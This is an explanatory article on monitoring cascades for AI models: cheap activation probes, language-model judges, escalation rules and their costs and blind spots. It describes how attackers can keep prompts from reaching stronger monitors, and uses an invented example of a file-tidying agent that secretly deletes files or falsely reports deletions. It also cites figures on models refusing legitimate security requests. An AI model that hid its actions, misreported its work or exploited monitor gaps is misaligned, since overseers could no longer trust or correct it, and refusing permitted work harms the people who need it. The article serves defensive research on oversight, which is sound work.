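# Routing cases for review when a cheap AI monitor misses distinctions the model can draw

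## What a monitoring cascade is, and what it means for a monitor to lack a concept

Companies that offer AI models to the public also run software that screens for users who want help with weapons or break-ins and, increasingly, for unauthorised actions by the model itself. A program that scores a model's conversations or actions for harm is called a monitor, and the model it screens is the guarded model. Good monitors are expensive to run, so developers often put several in a row. A cheap monitor scores all the traffic and sends a small part of it to a more expensive one, which may in turn send some cases to a person. This sequence is called a monitoring cascade, and sending a case to the next stage is called escalation.

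A cheap monitor lacks a concept when its score does not reflect a distinction that matters for the verdict, so that harmful and harmless cases score alike. A later stage may well have the concept, but that only helps with the cases the cheap monitor sends on.

### One request through three stages

A security analyst who finds malicious software on a company's server might paste part of it into a chatbot and ask, "how does this persistence mechanism work?" (A persistence mechanism is whatever lets the software survive a restart.) *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a question that a defender and an attacker would ask in the same words.

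While the guarded model processes the question, the cheap monitor gives it a score, say 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the developer has set the escalation threshold at 0.5, the case goes to the judge, a language model that reads the conversation and decides whether it is harmful. The judge may clear the question, in which case the analyst notices at most a short pause, or it may block the answer. After a block, the account may go to a human reviewer, who can look at the user's other questions and close the account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the safety documentation for a 2025 product that browses the web and runs code for its user, describes a similar cascade for biology. A fast classifier and a reasoning model check the traffic in real time and can hold back an answer. Human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, help find and ban users who make such requests.

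Why not let the judge read everything? Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google DeepMind, estimate that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. A smaller judge is still a noticeable expense: at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, screening one model with a smaller sibling added about a quarter. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, who report that figure, write the cost of a two-stage cascade as

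C = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap monitor, c₂ the cost of the judge, and f the share of harmless traffic that goes on to the judge. (Harmful traffic is rare enough to leave out.) Suppose the cheap monitor costs 0.1% as much as the guarded model, an illustrative figure from the same work, and the judge costs as much as the guarded model itself. Escalating 2% of the traffic then adds 2.1% to the bill instead of 100%. Nearly all of that is the judge's share, so a developer who wants a cheaper cascade has to escalate fewer cases.

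### The monitors and how developers measure them

The cheapest monitor in common use is the activation probe. As a language model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into long lists of numbers, its activations. A simple probe averages these lists into one list h, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

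Here w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ is the squeezing function. The guarded model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. After training on attack requests, the probe should give a high score to "How do I execute a SQL injection attack".

Two other kinds of monitor are themselves language models. A prompted classifier is a general-purpose model given a written instruction and the conversation to judge; Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way. A fine-tuned classifier is a model that the developer has retrained on labelled examples to do this one job. Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them attempts to extract information about bioweapons. Ready-made fine-tuned classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are called guard models. Most have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, according to *A Reproducible,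 License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026). Either kind of classifier can serve as the judge, and a small enough one can be the cheap monitor.

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary harmless requests. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches. The same classifier missed 8.6% of short attack prompts, so its recall on them was 91.4%. For a monitor that gives a score, both figures depend on the threshold, so researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which covers all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Detecting High-Stakes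 Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 for probes that detect conversations in which a mistake could seriously hurt the user.

AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is in practice, because developers can tolerate only a very low false-positive rate, and that region is a small part of the curve. Cunningham and colleagues replaced AUROC with a measure that focuses on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

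The reason for such strictness is the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a monitor has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in a hundred is correct. The base rate also affects calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a monitor gives match how often cases are actually harmful. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are harmful. A monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts will tend to give probabilities far too high for real traffic unless the developer corrects them.

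Latency is the delay a check adds. The guard models in *RealGuard* (2026) take 27 to 57 milliseconds for a routine decision. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) gives a figure of around a second per item for a detector built on a large language model. In a cascade, only the escalated cases wait that long.

### Four reasons why a monitor misses a distinction

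A stronger judge is a remedy for some missing concepts and useless against others, depending on why the concept is missing.

The monitor may not receive the information it needs. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built read the user's prompt but not the reply, so a prompt gets the same score whether the model refuses or gives a working recipe. An attacker can also spread a project over many conversations, each harmless on its own. A more capable monitor doesn't help if it gets the same text; the developer has to supply more context. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for a model with strong hacking abilities, reports work on context that spans conversations, and wider context in monitoring for high-risk users. The second measure helps only after a user has been marked as high-risk.

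A monitor may also receive the text it needs but lack the features to draw the distinction. A probe can only combine the numbers that the guarded model produces, and in a weak model those numbers may not encode the distinction. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to tell whether a reply does what the user asked. On Gemma-3-27B, Google's open 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the same kinds of conversation as the test reached an AUROC of 0.98. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, Checkervarty found that the concept was not learnable at all. These probes read one middle layer of the model, so the information could conceivably be elsewhere in it. Still, the remedy for that monitor is a judge with richer features rather than better training data.

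Perhaps more often, the features encode the distinction but nobody labelled it in training. On the larger model, a probe trained on real examples of one way of failing an instruction, such as an unjustified refusal, typically scored only 0.59 on the other ways, such as contradicting a document the user supplied. This is little better than chance. Training on examples of the kind being tested brought scores close to 1, and Checkervarty estimates that 7 to 17 examples of a kind give half of the possible improvement.

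Kale and Vishwanath found the same weakness in probes for prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. They used six open models and the usual training data, in which the harmless examples come from other moments of the attacked conversations. The resulting classifier flagged a median of 95% of harmless notices that were formatted like an attack. When the researchers added such notices to the training data, together with attack-free versions of the same conversations, the figure fell to 11% with the same type of classifier. The standard test had not revealed the weakness. Seven numbers about text length and position in the conversation, without access to the model's activations, were enough to score at least 0.96 on it in the applications used for training. In applications new to the probe, however, the retrained version caught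 58% of injections without attack-like formatting at the default threshold, against 95% for the standard probe.

So a missing label can be easy to add. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) supports this, reporting useful probes trained on very few positive examples and many negative ones, although one of the concepts tested was as simple as spam. Knowing which label to add is harder. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* warns that developers must choose in advance what to monitor and risk blind spots if they overlook something. If the case reaches a judge that already has the concept, the judge can make up for the gap.

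Finally, some distinctions are not in the text. An authorised security tester and an intruder may type identical requests, differing only in that the tester has a contract. Campbell and colleagues examined 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, and three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. Requests that mentioned authorisation were refused more often (21.8%, against 11.6% without it), and when the researchers removed the mention from the same tasks, the rate dropped to 13.7%. The study measured refusals by the models themselves, not verdicts by separate monitors, and newer models may respond differently. Still, discounting the claim makes some sense, because an intruder can type it too. No judge, however capable, can tell the two apart from the transcript. The developer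 needs evidence from elsewhere, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the documentation for a model from 2026, points security professionals to a programme where they can apply for models with fewer safeguards.

### Errors in both directions

A monitor that lacks a concept both misses harm and raises false alarms. If the analyst and an attacker both score 0.4, no threshold can separate them. A threshold of 0.5 lets both through unread, and a threshold of 0.3 stops or delays both.

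The false alarms fall mainly on people whose work depends on the distinction. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary traffic but 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and it still missed some real attacks. Few users ask such questions, so these false alarms would barely change an average over all users. In the competition data, the models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and none of those about reading logs. OpenAI concedes in *Path to Astra* that its extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

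### The routing rules

Confidence-based deferral escalates the cases the cheap monitor is least sure about. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheaper judge's verdict stands if its confidence reaches a set level; otherwise a stronger judge decides without seeing the first verdict. With a probe, the developer sets two thresholds, accepts scores below the lower one as "harmless" and scores above the upper one as "harmful", and escalates the cases in between. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a variant that escalates when several cheap models disagree. The possible gain is large. On one benchmark, the stronger judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge* corrected 60 of the cheaper one's 75 errors. But deferral escalates only the errors a monitor makes with low confidence, and a monitor that lacks a concept can be confidently wrong.

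A suspicion threshold escalates every case above a certain score, however sure the monitor is. If the probe scores a request at 0.99, deferral accepts the verdict "harmful", whereas a suspicion threshold sends the request to the judge, which may clear the user if the request is harmless. Neither rule escalates a request that scores near 0. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an attacker who can make the weak model certain that a prompt is safe will keep that prompt from reaching the strong model.

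Recognising a subject is easier than recognising harm. In OpenAI's biology cascade, the first classifier only decides whether content concerns biology, and it sends everything it identifies as biology to the reasoning model. The classifier needs no concept of harm, so it cannot miss a case because it lacks one. It can still fail to recognise the subject, and the reasoning model has to read a lot of ordinary biology. Subject alone is not enough to decide the final verdict. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is inadequate where the same help serves attackers and defenders.

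A random audit sends a fixed share of all traffic to a stronger reviewer, whatever the monitor's score. It provides weak protection. If the cheap monitor misses 100 harmful requests in a million, a reviewer doing a 1% audit reads 10,000 cases and finds about one of the 100. But the audit includes cases the monitor scored as safe, so it can reveal a kind of harm that the score does not reflect.

Each of these rules must also specify where to send cases. A judge answers in seconds and can review thousands of cases, while a person is slower and more expensive. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) proposes sending uncertain or high-risk cases to a larger model, then sending those that remain uncertain to human review. A person can also look beyond the conversation, for instance by asking for proof that the owner consented to a security test. With only the transcript, a human reviewer is no better placed than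 the judge to tell an authorized tester from an intruder.

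## A worked example: harmful and harmless requests that get the same score

An invented example shows how a monitor can do well on the usual measures and still send none of the harmful exchanges to the judge. An AI agent tidies up customers' files and then writes each customer a short report. It handles 100,000 exchanges a day, of which 200 are harmful. In 100 of these, the agent deletes files and does not mention it. In the other 100, it reports a deletion that never happened, so a customer may believe that confidential data is gone. The remaining 99,800 exchanges are harmless. In half of them the agent deletes files and reports it, and in the other half it does neither.

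The cheap monitor is a linear classifier with two features. Feature d is 1 if the agent deleted something and 0 otherwise. Feature m is 1 if the report mentions a deletion and 0 otherwise. The monitor computes

w₁d + w₂m + b

and converts the sum into a probability of harm. An exchange is harmful when exactly one of the two features is 1, and no choice of weights can express that. The two harmful combinations have the sums w₁ + b and w₂ + b. The two harmless ones have b and w₁ + w₂ + b. Each pair adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so no threshold can have both harmful sums above it and both harmless sums below.

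More training data would not help, because neither feature predicts harm on its own. Of the 50,000 exchanges with a deletion, 100 (0.2%) are harmful, and the rate is the same for the 50,000 without one. The rate is also the same whether or not the report mentions a deletion. The best-fitting weights are therefore both zero, and the monitor gives every exchange a 0.2% chance of harm.

Spanioli and David (2026) point out this limit of additive classifiers in *GATEWATCH* and propose using small circuits of logic gates instead, which can include an "exactly one" gate. On 24 tasks with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, their circuits averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for probes with about 16,000 features. The circuits used only about four features each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, but it gives no sign that ordinary probes lose much accuracy without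 one.

The monitor in the example is perfectly calibrated, since 0.2% of the exchanges are harmful. It classifies all 100,000 exchanges as harmless, which makes it 99.8% accurate even though it misses all 200 harmful ones.

### Why no routing rule can pick out the 200

Suppose φ(x) denotes all the information the cheap monitor has about a case x. A routing rule r that relies on the monitor maps φ(x) to a probability of escalation. If φ(x) = φ(x′) for two cases x and x′, then r(φ(x)) = r(φ(x′)), so both are equally likely to be escalated. This holds whether r is a threshold, a large neural network or random selection.

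Any such rule therefore escalates the same share q of the harmful and the harmless cases in a group with identical features. The developer has to make 100,000q judge calls to reach 200q harmful exchanges, or 500 calls for each one, no matter which of these rules it uses.

Whether the rule can pick out the harmful exchanges depends on which features φ includes. If φ includes only the score, the rule can't distinguish between any of the 100,000 exchanges. If φ includes d and m, the developer can escalate whenever exactly one of them is 1, which sends the judge all 200 harmful exchanges and no harmless ones. But if the monitor reads only the reports and has no record of what the agent did, m is the only feature. Since 0.2% of the exchanges are harmful at either value of m, no function of m will help. A developer who finds a group like this should therefore check whether the available features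 distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones before paying for a judge.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied a real case of identical features among emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals assess these patients with a standard risk score that has nine inputs, such as pulse and blood pressure. Patients with the same inputs get the same score, since "no function can distinguish patients who are observationally indistinguishable", but a doctor can tell them apart by examining them. The study grouped 2,893 patients so that everyone in a group had the same nine inputs. Within these groups, doctors' decisions to admit still tended to match which patients later needed urgent treatment, died or had to return. Most groups had only a handful of patients, so the evidence is only suggestive.

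Overall, though, the doctors made the right decision for 55% of patients, compared with 79% for a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7. But they admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need admission, compared with 73% under the rule. A second opinion can add information and still lower average accuracy, which matters for the judge discussed below.

A second reader may also notice something the first missed in the same input. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared eight algorithms with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. For 148 patients, all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists had only the same images, yet they correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who did not have the condition. They also missed between 7% and 27% of those who did. Similarly, a judge that reads the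 same transcript as the cheap monitor has better features to work with but makes errors of its own.

### What it costs to look inside the group

Under confidence-based deferral, the developer might escalate every exchange that scores between 5% and 95%. The group scores 0.2%, so the monitor's verdict is final for every exchange in it. A suspicion threshold has the same result. Moving the lower limit below 0.2% would send all 100,000 exchanges to the judge.

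Suppose the judge has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If it reviews the whole group, it catches 180 of the 200 harmful exchanges and flags 998 of the 99,800 harmless ones. At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 98 hours to check all 1,178. The alternative is to send the judge a random 1% of the group.

| Rule for the group | Judge calls a day | Harms caught | False alarms | Human review |
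|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based deferral or suspicion threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1% random audit | 1,000 | 1.8 on average | about 10 | about 1 hour |
| Judge reads everything | 100,000 | 180 | 998 | about 98 hours |

The audit prevents less than 1% of the harm, but it soon reveals that the harm exists. Each harmful exchange has a 1% chance of being selected, and the judge catches 90% of those selected, so the chance of catching any given one is 0.9%. The chance of missing all 200 in a day is 0.991²⁰⁰, or about 16%, which leaves an 84% chance of catching at least one. Over two days, that chance rises to 97%.

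The audit also collects labelled examples. Checkervarty estimates that 7 to 17 examples per kind are enough for a substantial improvement, though on a different task. If that estimate holds here, an audit that finds 0.9 examples a day of each of the two kinds of harm would collect enough in one to three weeks. The examples are useful only if the monitor has features that can separate them.

### Rules that maximise accuracy

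Should the developer send the whole group to the judge? The oldest formal answer comes from C. K. Chow, who described the best rule for declining to classify a case in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If an error costs 1 and declining costs c, the classifier should decline when

highest class probability ≤ 1 − c

in the form that *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives. The monitor's highest class probability is 99.8%, for "harmless". Under Chow's rule, the developer would escalate the group only if an escalation cost no more than 0.2% of an error.

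Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give a version for errors that differ in severity, which declines to answer when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from declining. If a missed harm has a loss of M, the expected loss from answering "harmless" is 0.002M, so escalation is better when M is more than 500 times the loss from an escalation. They also prove that a developer who sets a limit on escalations, instead of assigning a loss to each one, should use the same kind of rule and escalate the cases with the highest expected loss first.

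Chow's rule depends on exact probabilities. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using it when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as any trained monitor's are. Using the rule in a cascade also amounts to assuming that the second stage is always right.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, drop the assumption of a perfect second stage. They prove that the rule with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost is to escalate a case when

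P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

where c is now the cost of calling the second model, measured in errors. The judge is right about 180 harmful exchanges and 98,802 harmless ones, which makes 98,982 out of 100,000, or about 99.0%. The monitor is right 99.8% of the time. The difference is negative, so the developer should not escalate the group even if the judge were free. The judge would remove 180 errors and add 998.

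The rule applies case by case, so someone who knew everything about each exchange would escalate only the harmful ones. But the developer has to choose before the judge has read any of them. At that point, every exchange in the group has the same pair of probabilities, so a developer following the rule escalates none of them.

This answer depends on counting a false alarm as equal to a missed harm. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that their set-up extends easily to unequal costs. Let M be what catching one harm saves, after the five minutes needed to confirm the flag. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and J the cost of a judge call. Sending the whole group to the judge pays when

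180M > 998F + 100,000J

or, dividing by 180, when

M > 5.5F + 556J

Using the judge is worthwhile only if a missed harm costs more than about 5.5 false alarms plus 556 judge calls. The 556 is the 500 from the perfect-judge calculation divided by the judge's recall of 90%. If a judge call costs one cent and a false alarm costs five dollars of a reviewer's time, the break-even point is about $33. Secretly deleting a customer's archive may well cost more than that, and a wrong remark about an empty folder probably does not. The break-even point rises sharply as the harm gets rarer. With 20 harmful exchanges in the group instead of 200, it would be about $333.

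A developer who tunes the escalation rule to maximise accuracy will leave groups like this one unreviewed, so accuracy is the wrong target for a monitor of rare harms. A developer who instead weighs missed harms against unnecessary reviews must still escalate either every request in the group or none of them, apart from any reviewed in an audit, because they all get the same score.

### When confidence is enough

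Deferring the cases where the first model is least confident often works well. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that it is as good as the optimal rule when ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. The simplest example is a second model with the same error rate on every case, because the gain from escalation then depends only on how likely the first model is to be wrong.

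The researchers tested three situations in which the rankings differ, all with image classifiers. In one, the first model had learned all the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while the second specialised in dogs. It had seen every dog picture but only some of the others. Deferring by confidence was highly competitive when the second model had instead seen all the pictures. When it had seen only 4% or 2% of the non-dog pictures, deferring by confidence sent it many images that it handled worse than the first model did. A judge built for biological weapons would be in a similar position if the cheap monitor also sent it doubtful cases about fraud.

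Noisy labels cause a different kind of waste. In another image collection, CIFAR-100, the training images for 10 or 25 of the 100 classes were given random labels. The first model was unsure about those classes, so deferral by confidence escalated them, but the second model did no better on them. For a monitor, the closest match is the security tester whose contract is not in the transcript. The cheap monitor may well be unsure about that case, but escalating it would not help.

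In the third experiment, the mix of cases changed between training and testing. Both models trained on many images of some classes and few of the others, but the test had equal numbers of each class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the smaller model's confidence poorly predicted which images the larger model would do better on. The same problem arises for monitors whenever attackers change their methods.

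In all three situations, a learned rule did better than confidence over at least part of the range. The rule was a small network that the researchers trained to predict, from the first model's output probabilities, whether the second model would improve on the first model's answer. The network can overfit, as it did in one version of the dog experiment, where it fitted its training cases closely but failed on new ones.

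The failure in the file-tidying example is different. There the monitor is both highly confident and more accurate than the judge, so deferral by confidence agrees with the rule that maximises accuracy, and both miss the harmful exchanges. A learned rule of this kind would not help either, because its only input is the monitor's output, which is the same for all 100,000 exchanges. A probe trained on activations to predict when the judge would help has more information to use, and the next section describes an attempt to build one.

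### Variation hidden behind one score

Statisticians have a measure for what the monitor's score conceals. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. On average 60% of them have cancer, as they should. But the group might consist of some people who all have it and others of whom only 20% do. The grouping loss measures this spread. In its simplest form it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score:

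GL(p) = Var[true probability | score = p]

If the two kinds of people are equally common, the grouping loss is 0.16. Recalibration does not reduce this loss, because it changes the number assigned to the group but still gives both kinds of people the same number.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best way to decide from the score alone is to recalibrate it and then apply a threshold set by the losses from each kind of error. If wrongly blocking a harmless exchange has loss B, missing a harm has loss M and correct decisions have no loss, that threshold is B/(B + M). A score of 0.2% reaches it only when M is at least 499 times B. Without a judge, the developer should therefore block all 100,000 exchanges if M is that large, and otherwise allow them all.

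The same work divides the shortfall from perfect decisions into a part that recalibration removes and a part that comes from grouping unlike cases. In the example, the first part is zero. If the developer allows every request, the second part is the entire loss from the 200 missed harms.

The grouping loss can be misleadingly small when harm is rare. If the full record is enough to determine whether each exchange is harmful, every true probability in the example is 0 or 1, and their variance is 0.002 × 0.998, or about 0.002. That is a small fraction of the figure in the cancer example, even though the monitor misses every harmful exchange. A developer who averages the grouping loss over all traffic could easily mistake it for noise, so it makes sense to weight it by how serious a miss would be.

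Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated this hidden variation, measured as grouping loss, by dividing the cases at each confidence level into regions and comparing how often the model was right in each. They tested 15 image models trained on ordinary photographs. Most of the models showed substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renderings, even after recalibration, but there was little or none on ordinary photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic also showed grouping loss on topics it had not trained on, with no evidence of any on familiar ones. This suggests that developers should worry most about traffic unlike the training data. A test set that resembles the training data may not reveal the problem.

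The estimate is a lower bound, because cases within a region can still vary. It also requires correct labels for cases the monitor scored as safe, which developers do not normally have unless they audit. If the features the researchers use to form the regions are the same for harmful and harmless cases, the method finds nothing.

Language models' confidence in their own answers has this weakness too. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and estimated its confidence from how consistently it answered. Overall, the confidence closely matched the share of correct answers. The match was also satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Calibrating each subgroup separately reduced the problem,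 but that works when the developer can tell which subgroup a case belongs to, and a monitor that lacks the relevant concept can't provide that information.

### Who benefits when a model declines to answer

Escalating uncertain cases improves the average accuracy of the verdicts that the cheap monitor keeps. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) examined how this gain is spread across groups. They used five image and text datasets on which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and then fail on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed.

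On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models declined more of the uncertain cases, but accuracy in the worst group rose less or fell. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, letting the model decline half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell. The more confident the model was about a member of that group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

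Jones and colleagues also show that, for a broad family of symmetric, roughly bell-shaped distributions of confidence, declining uncertain cases raises a group's accuracy if the model was already right about more than half of the group, and lowers it otherwise. Accuracy on the worst group in CelebA started below half. A monitor's accuracy is likely to start below half, too, on harmful requests that depend on a concept it lacks, and in the file-tidying example the monitor is right about none of them. Deferral could improve its accuracy on the rest of the company's traffic without catching any of the 200.

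A training method that minimises the error on the worst group, instead of the average error, removed much of the disparity. With this method, declining uncertain cases improved accuracy in the worst group on every dataset. The method needs training labels that show which group each example belongs to. When the monitor is missing a concept, a developer can supply those labels only after someone has noticed the group, for instance through an audit.

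## Sending the uncertain cases to a language model: the high-stakes probe experiments

Two research teams have tested passing cases from an activation probe to a language-model judge, using the same collection of conversations. One team escalated the cases on which the probe was least certain. The other trained a second probe to predict where the judge would do better. This second probe could in principle escalate a case that the first probe scores confidently but wrongly, which escalating only the least certain cases never does.

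### A probe for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations in which the guarded model's answer could lead to significant harm. A patient's question about a drug dose can be high-stakes even though the patient means well, so the label is a reason to look more closely at a conversation and doesn't imply that the user has bad intentions.

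GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote about 8,000 training texts in matched pairs. In one pair, the first text is about a coastal town that needs evidence against a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea, and the second is about a teacher who wants to revive interest in a school compost project. The team discarded texts that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous and texts that relied heavily on telltale words such as "emergency" or "trivial". Such words are a strong clue, since a classifier that used only word counts correctly labelled 88.9% of the training data.

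The probes read the activations at layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The simple probe described earlier gives every token (a word or part of a word) equal weight. The design that did best in development, an attention probe, learns which tokens should count:

score = σ(Σ αₜ (w · aₜ)), with αₜ proportional to exp(q · aₜ)

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t. The learned weights w measure how high-stakes the token looks, and the learned weights q determine its share αₜ of the total. In one example, the word "jammer" looks high-stakes, but most of the weight falls on "research" and "purposes", so the conversation gets a low score.

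This probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a judge with 8 billion parameters. The paper's claim that probes use about a million times less compute is based on these figures. The calculation excludes the compute needed to produce the activations, because the guarded model produces them anyway.

The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets: chatbot requests, conversations with tool-using agents, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, posts about mental health, and multilingual attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too. They checked a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time but with each other only 77.6%, so the concept of "high stakes" is fuzzy.

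On average, the probes ranked conversations about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither is good enough to be the only monitor if false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using the probe as a first filter at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more high-stakes conversations. If a judge that costs as much as the guarded model then reviewed every flagged conversation, the judge calls alone would add 20% to 40% to the bill.

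Later work on the same benchmark also found that a monitor can rank cases well but miss many high-stakes ones at a fixed alarm threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, combined activations with features of the visible text and reached an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the combined monitor caught only 64% of the high-stakes cases.

### Sending the middle of the ranking to the judge

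Suppose 1,000 conversations arrive and the developer can afford to have the judge read 10% of them. McKenzie and colleagues route them as follows:

1. The probe scores all 1,000 conversations, and the system ranks them by score.
2. The 100 conversations nearest the median, roughly those ranked 451st to 550th, go to the judge.
3. For these 100, the final score is the average of the probe's score and the judge's.
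4. For the other 900, the probe's score stands.

The team escalated scores near the median rather than near 0.5 because the probes were poorly calibrated. They usually gave scores that were too low, so 0.5 was not where they made the most mistakes. In a test set that is half high-stakes and half low-stakes, the median is a reasonable guess at the boundary between them. The team also tried sending the highest or lowest scores to the judge, and replacing the probe's score with the judge's instead of averaging the two. Escalating scores near the median and averaging worked most consistently.

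For most of the judges, combining the judge with the probe worked better than using either alone. A fine-tuned judge with 8 billion parameters did as well reading only the 40% of cases nearest the median probe score as it did reading every case without the probe. Adding a fine-tuned judge with 1 billion parameters improved the results even though that judge was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. But adding a small judge that was prompted rather than fine-tuned made the results much worse. No combination did better than having the strongest judge, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, read every case, although the cascade came close with a fraction of the compute.

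The choice of the median depends on the balanced test set. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 conversations are high-stakes and that the probe performs as it did in the tests. Then 43 high-stakes conversations and 99 others would score above the 1% false-positive threshold. The judge would read the conversations ranked 4,501st to 5,500th, nearly all of them harmless. A high-stakes conversation would reach the judge only if it scored below more than 4,000 harmless ones. The researchers say in an appendix that they would not recommend this selection in deployment, where a high-stakes label would serve to flag a case for further checks. Their experiment is better evidence that a probe and a judge complement each other than that a developer should escalate the cases around the median.

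### Words that misled the probe

The team also wrote difficult prompts by hand. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". Jokes and harmless surrounding text sometimes lowered the score of serious content. For example, one request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona ended by asking for instructions on harassing people in the street. Ethical language could also mislead the probe, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering".

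A judge that reads the whole text could plausibly correct all of these errors, if it receives the cases. The false alarm about the emergency exit leads at most to a judge call or an unnecessary check. A joke that hides a serious request is a bigger problem. If the joke lowers the probe's score a little, the case may fall among the uncertain ones and reach the judge, but if it lowers the score a lot, the probe's score decides the case without the judge. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls such confident errors "unknown unknowns" and gives the example of a classifier that labels a white dog as a cat because its training pictures were unrepresentative.

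The probe also missed many cases in the outside datasets because the stakes depended on how the guarded model was being used. For example, a request for a stock price looks routine, but it is high-stakes if the model supplies live trading information to a financial firm. A judge would also need to be told how the model was being used.

### Predicting whether the judge would help

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, propose escalating by the benefit to be expected from the judge instead of by the probe's doubt. They define the delegation value of a conversation x with correct label y as

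v(x, y) = P_judge(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

where each term is the probability that the monitor gives to the correct label. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 and the judge gives it 0.9, the delegation value is 0.6. A negative value means that the judge would make the result worse. The idea resembles the optimal deferral rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues, with the monitors' stated probabilities in place of their true chances of being right.

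A deployed system cannot calculate this value because it lacks the correct label and the judge has not yet scored the case. The team therefore trained a second probe, here called the delegation probe, to estimate it. They ran the original probe and the judge on 1,380 labelled conversations, calculated v for each, and trained the delegation probe to predict v from the guarded model's activations. In use, a conversation goes to the judge if the estimate exceeds a threshold λ, and the judge's score replaces the original probe's. The system can decide on each conversation as it arrives, whereas ranking by distance from the median requires a batch.

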